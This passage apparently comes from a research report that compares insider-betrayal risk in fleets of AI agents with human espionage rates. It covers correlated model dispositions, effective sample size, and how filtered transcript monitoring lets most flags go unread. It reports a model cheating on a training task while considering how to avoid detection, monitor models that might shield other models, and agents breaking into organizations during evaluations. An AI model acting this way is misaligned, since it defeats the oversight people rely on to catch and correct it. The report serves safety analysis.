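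The choice of human population matters more. The table repeats the calculation with other rates from earlier sections. Its last column assumes that all 30,000 agents run on one model and that a single draw at the human rate decides whether all of them betray or none do.

| Human rate borrowed | Rate per million person-years | Expected betrayals per year | Chance of at least one if agents are independent | Chance if all share one disposition |
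|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known espionage by cleared Americans | 0.4 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| The same, adjusted for undetected spies | 2.1 | 0.063 | 6% | 1 in 480,000 |
| Deliberate incidents in companies, from surveys | 32 | 0.96 | 62% | 1 in 31,000 |
| Attacks by Afghan soldiers and police, 2012 | 129 | 3.9 | 98% | 1 in 7,700 |

The independent estimate ranges from about 1 percent to near certainty depending on the row, and nothing about the agents determines which row to use. An agent with access to source code resembles a cleared analyst in some ways and a software engineer who is about to change jobs in others.

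The expected number of betrayals is the same whether or not the agents are independent, but the outcomes differ. With independent agents, a company in the first row would see no betrayals in most years and occasionally one. If the agents shared a disposition, the company would almost always see none, but in rare cases it would see 30,000 at once. The CIA had a similar experience on a smaller scale with its agents in Cuba.

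The reassuring figures in the last column have no basis. The rate of 0.4 per million came from about 104 million person-years of people who mostly decided independently. If all copies of a model share a disposition, the sample size is the number of separately trained models, and only a few dozen advanced ones exist. Even if there had been 36 and none had ever betrayed its operator, by the rule of three the share of models that would do so could still be as high as 8 percent, about 200,000 times the borrowed rate. In fact, agents in several evaluations broke into real organizations in 2026, although whether that counts as betrayal depends on the definition.

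Even a few dozen overstates the sample, because models from one developer share data and methods. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note that agents already generate training data and supply some of the feedback that shapes later models. They fear a "misalignment cycle," in which each generation passes its faults to a more capable successor. A fault in one model would then make the same fault in the next more likely.

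Reality probably lies somewhere between complete independence and a single shared disposition, because copies of a model receive different tasks and instructions. Statisticians handle partly related observations with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the conduct of any two of them, which is 0 if their conduct is unrelated and 1 if it always matches. With a correlation of 0.001, the 30,000 agents provide as much information as about 970 independent ones. With 0.01 the equivalent number is about 100, and with 0.1 it is only 10. Nobody has published this correlation for agents at work. Even a small correlation makes a large fleet much less informative than its size suggests, so a year without incidents among 30,000 agents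 could be weak evidence about the model they run on.

### Findings that carry over better than the rate

Long detection lags, ignored warning signs and the large share of undetected cases are due at least as much to the spies' employers as to the spies themselves. Organizations will bring many of the same habits to overseeing AI agents.

Detection lags are unlikely to be as long for AI agents as for human insiders. Agents leave a record of what they do, and the incidents of 2026 came to light within days or months. But many human cases went undetected for a long time because nobody read the records, as with Hanssen's searches and Linwei Ding's uploads, and the same may well happen with agents. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week. Software filters and summarizes them, and people then read about 50, or 1 in 2,000. Most flags are presumably harmless, but a person sees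 a serious one only if it gets through the filter.

Warning signs in the human cases were easy to dismiss because each had an innocent explanation, such as Ames's supposedly rich in-laws. An AI agent's suspicious behavior can be dismissed as a bug, and that explanation is often correct. Developers have also admitted that staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Graves recalls that Israel received several warnings before the attack of October 1973 but gave them too little weight because its analysts assumed Egypt would not fight until it had air superiority. An organization convinced that its agents are only tools could similarly discount signs of concealment.

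The ratio of 2 to 12 true cases for each known one came from foreign intelligence archives and should not be applied to AI. It is safer to assume that some AI cases go undetected, and there are reasons to think the share could be large. In 2025 Martin and Mercer said few AI cases were known because nobody was looking. The monitors are also AI models, and Axios quotes a warning that oversight breaks down if a monitor protects another model instead of reporting it. Graves reports that Claude Mythos Preview once cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection, which its answers alone might not have revealed.

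Unlike a counterintelligence service, a company can estimate part of this share without waiting for a defector. Barrett and colleagues propose planting harmful changes in the invented robotics company's code and measuring what proportion its reviewers catch before the code goes into use. The estimate would cover only the kinds of harm the testers thought to plant.
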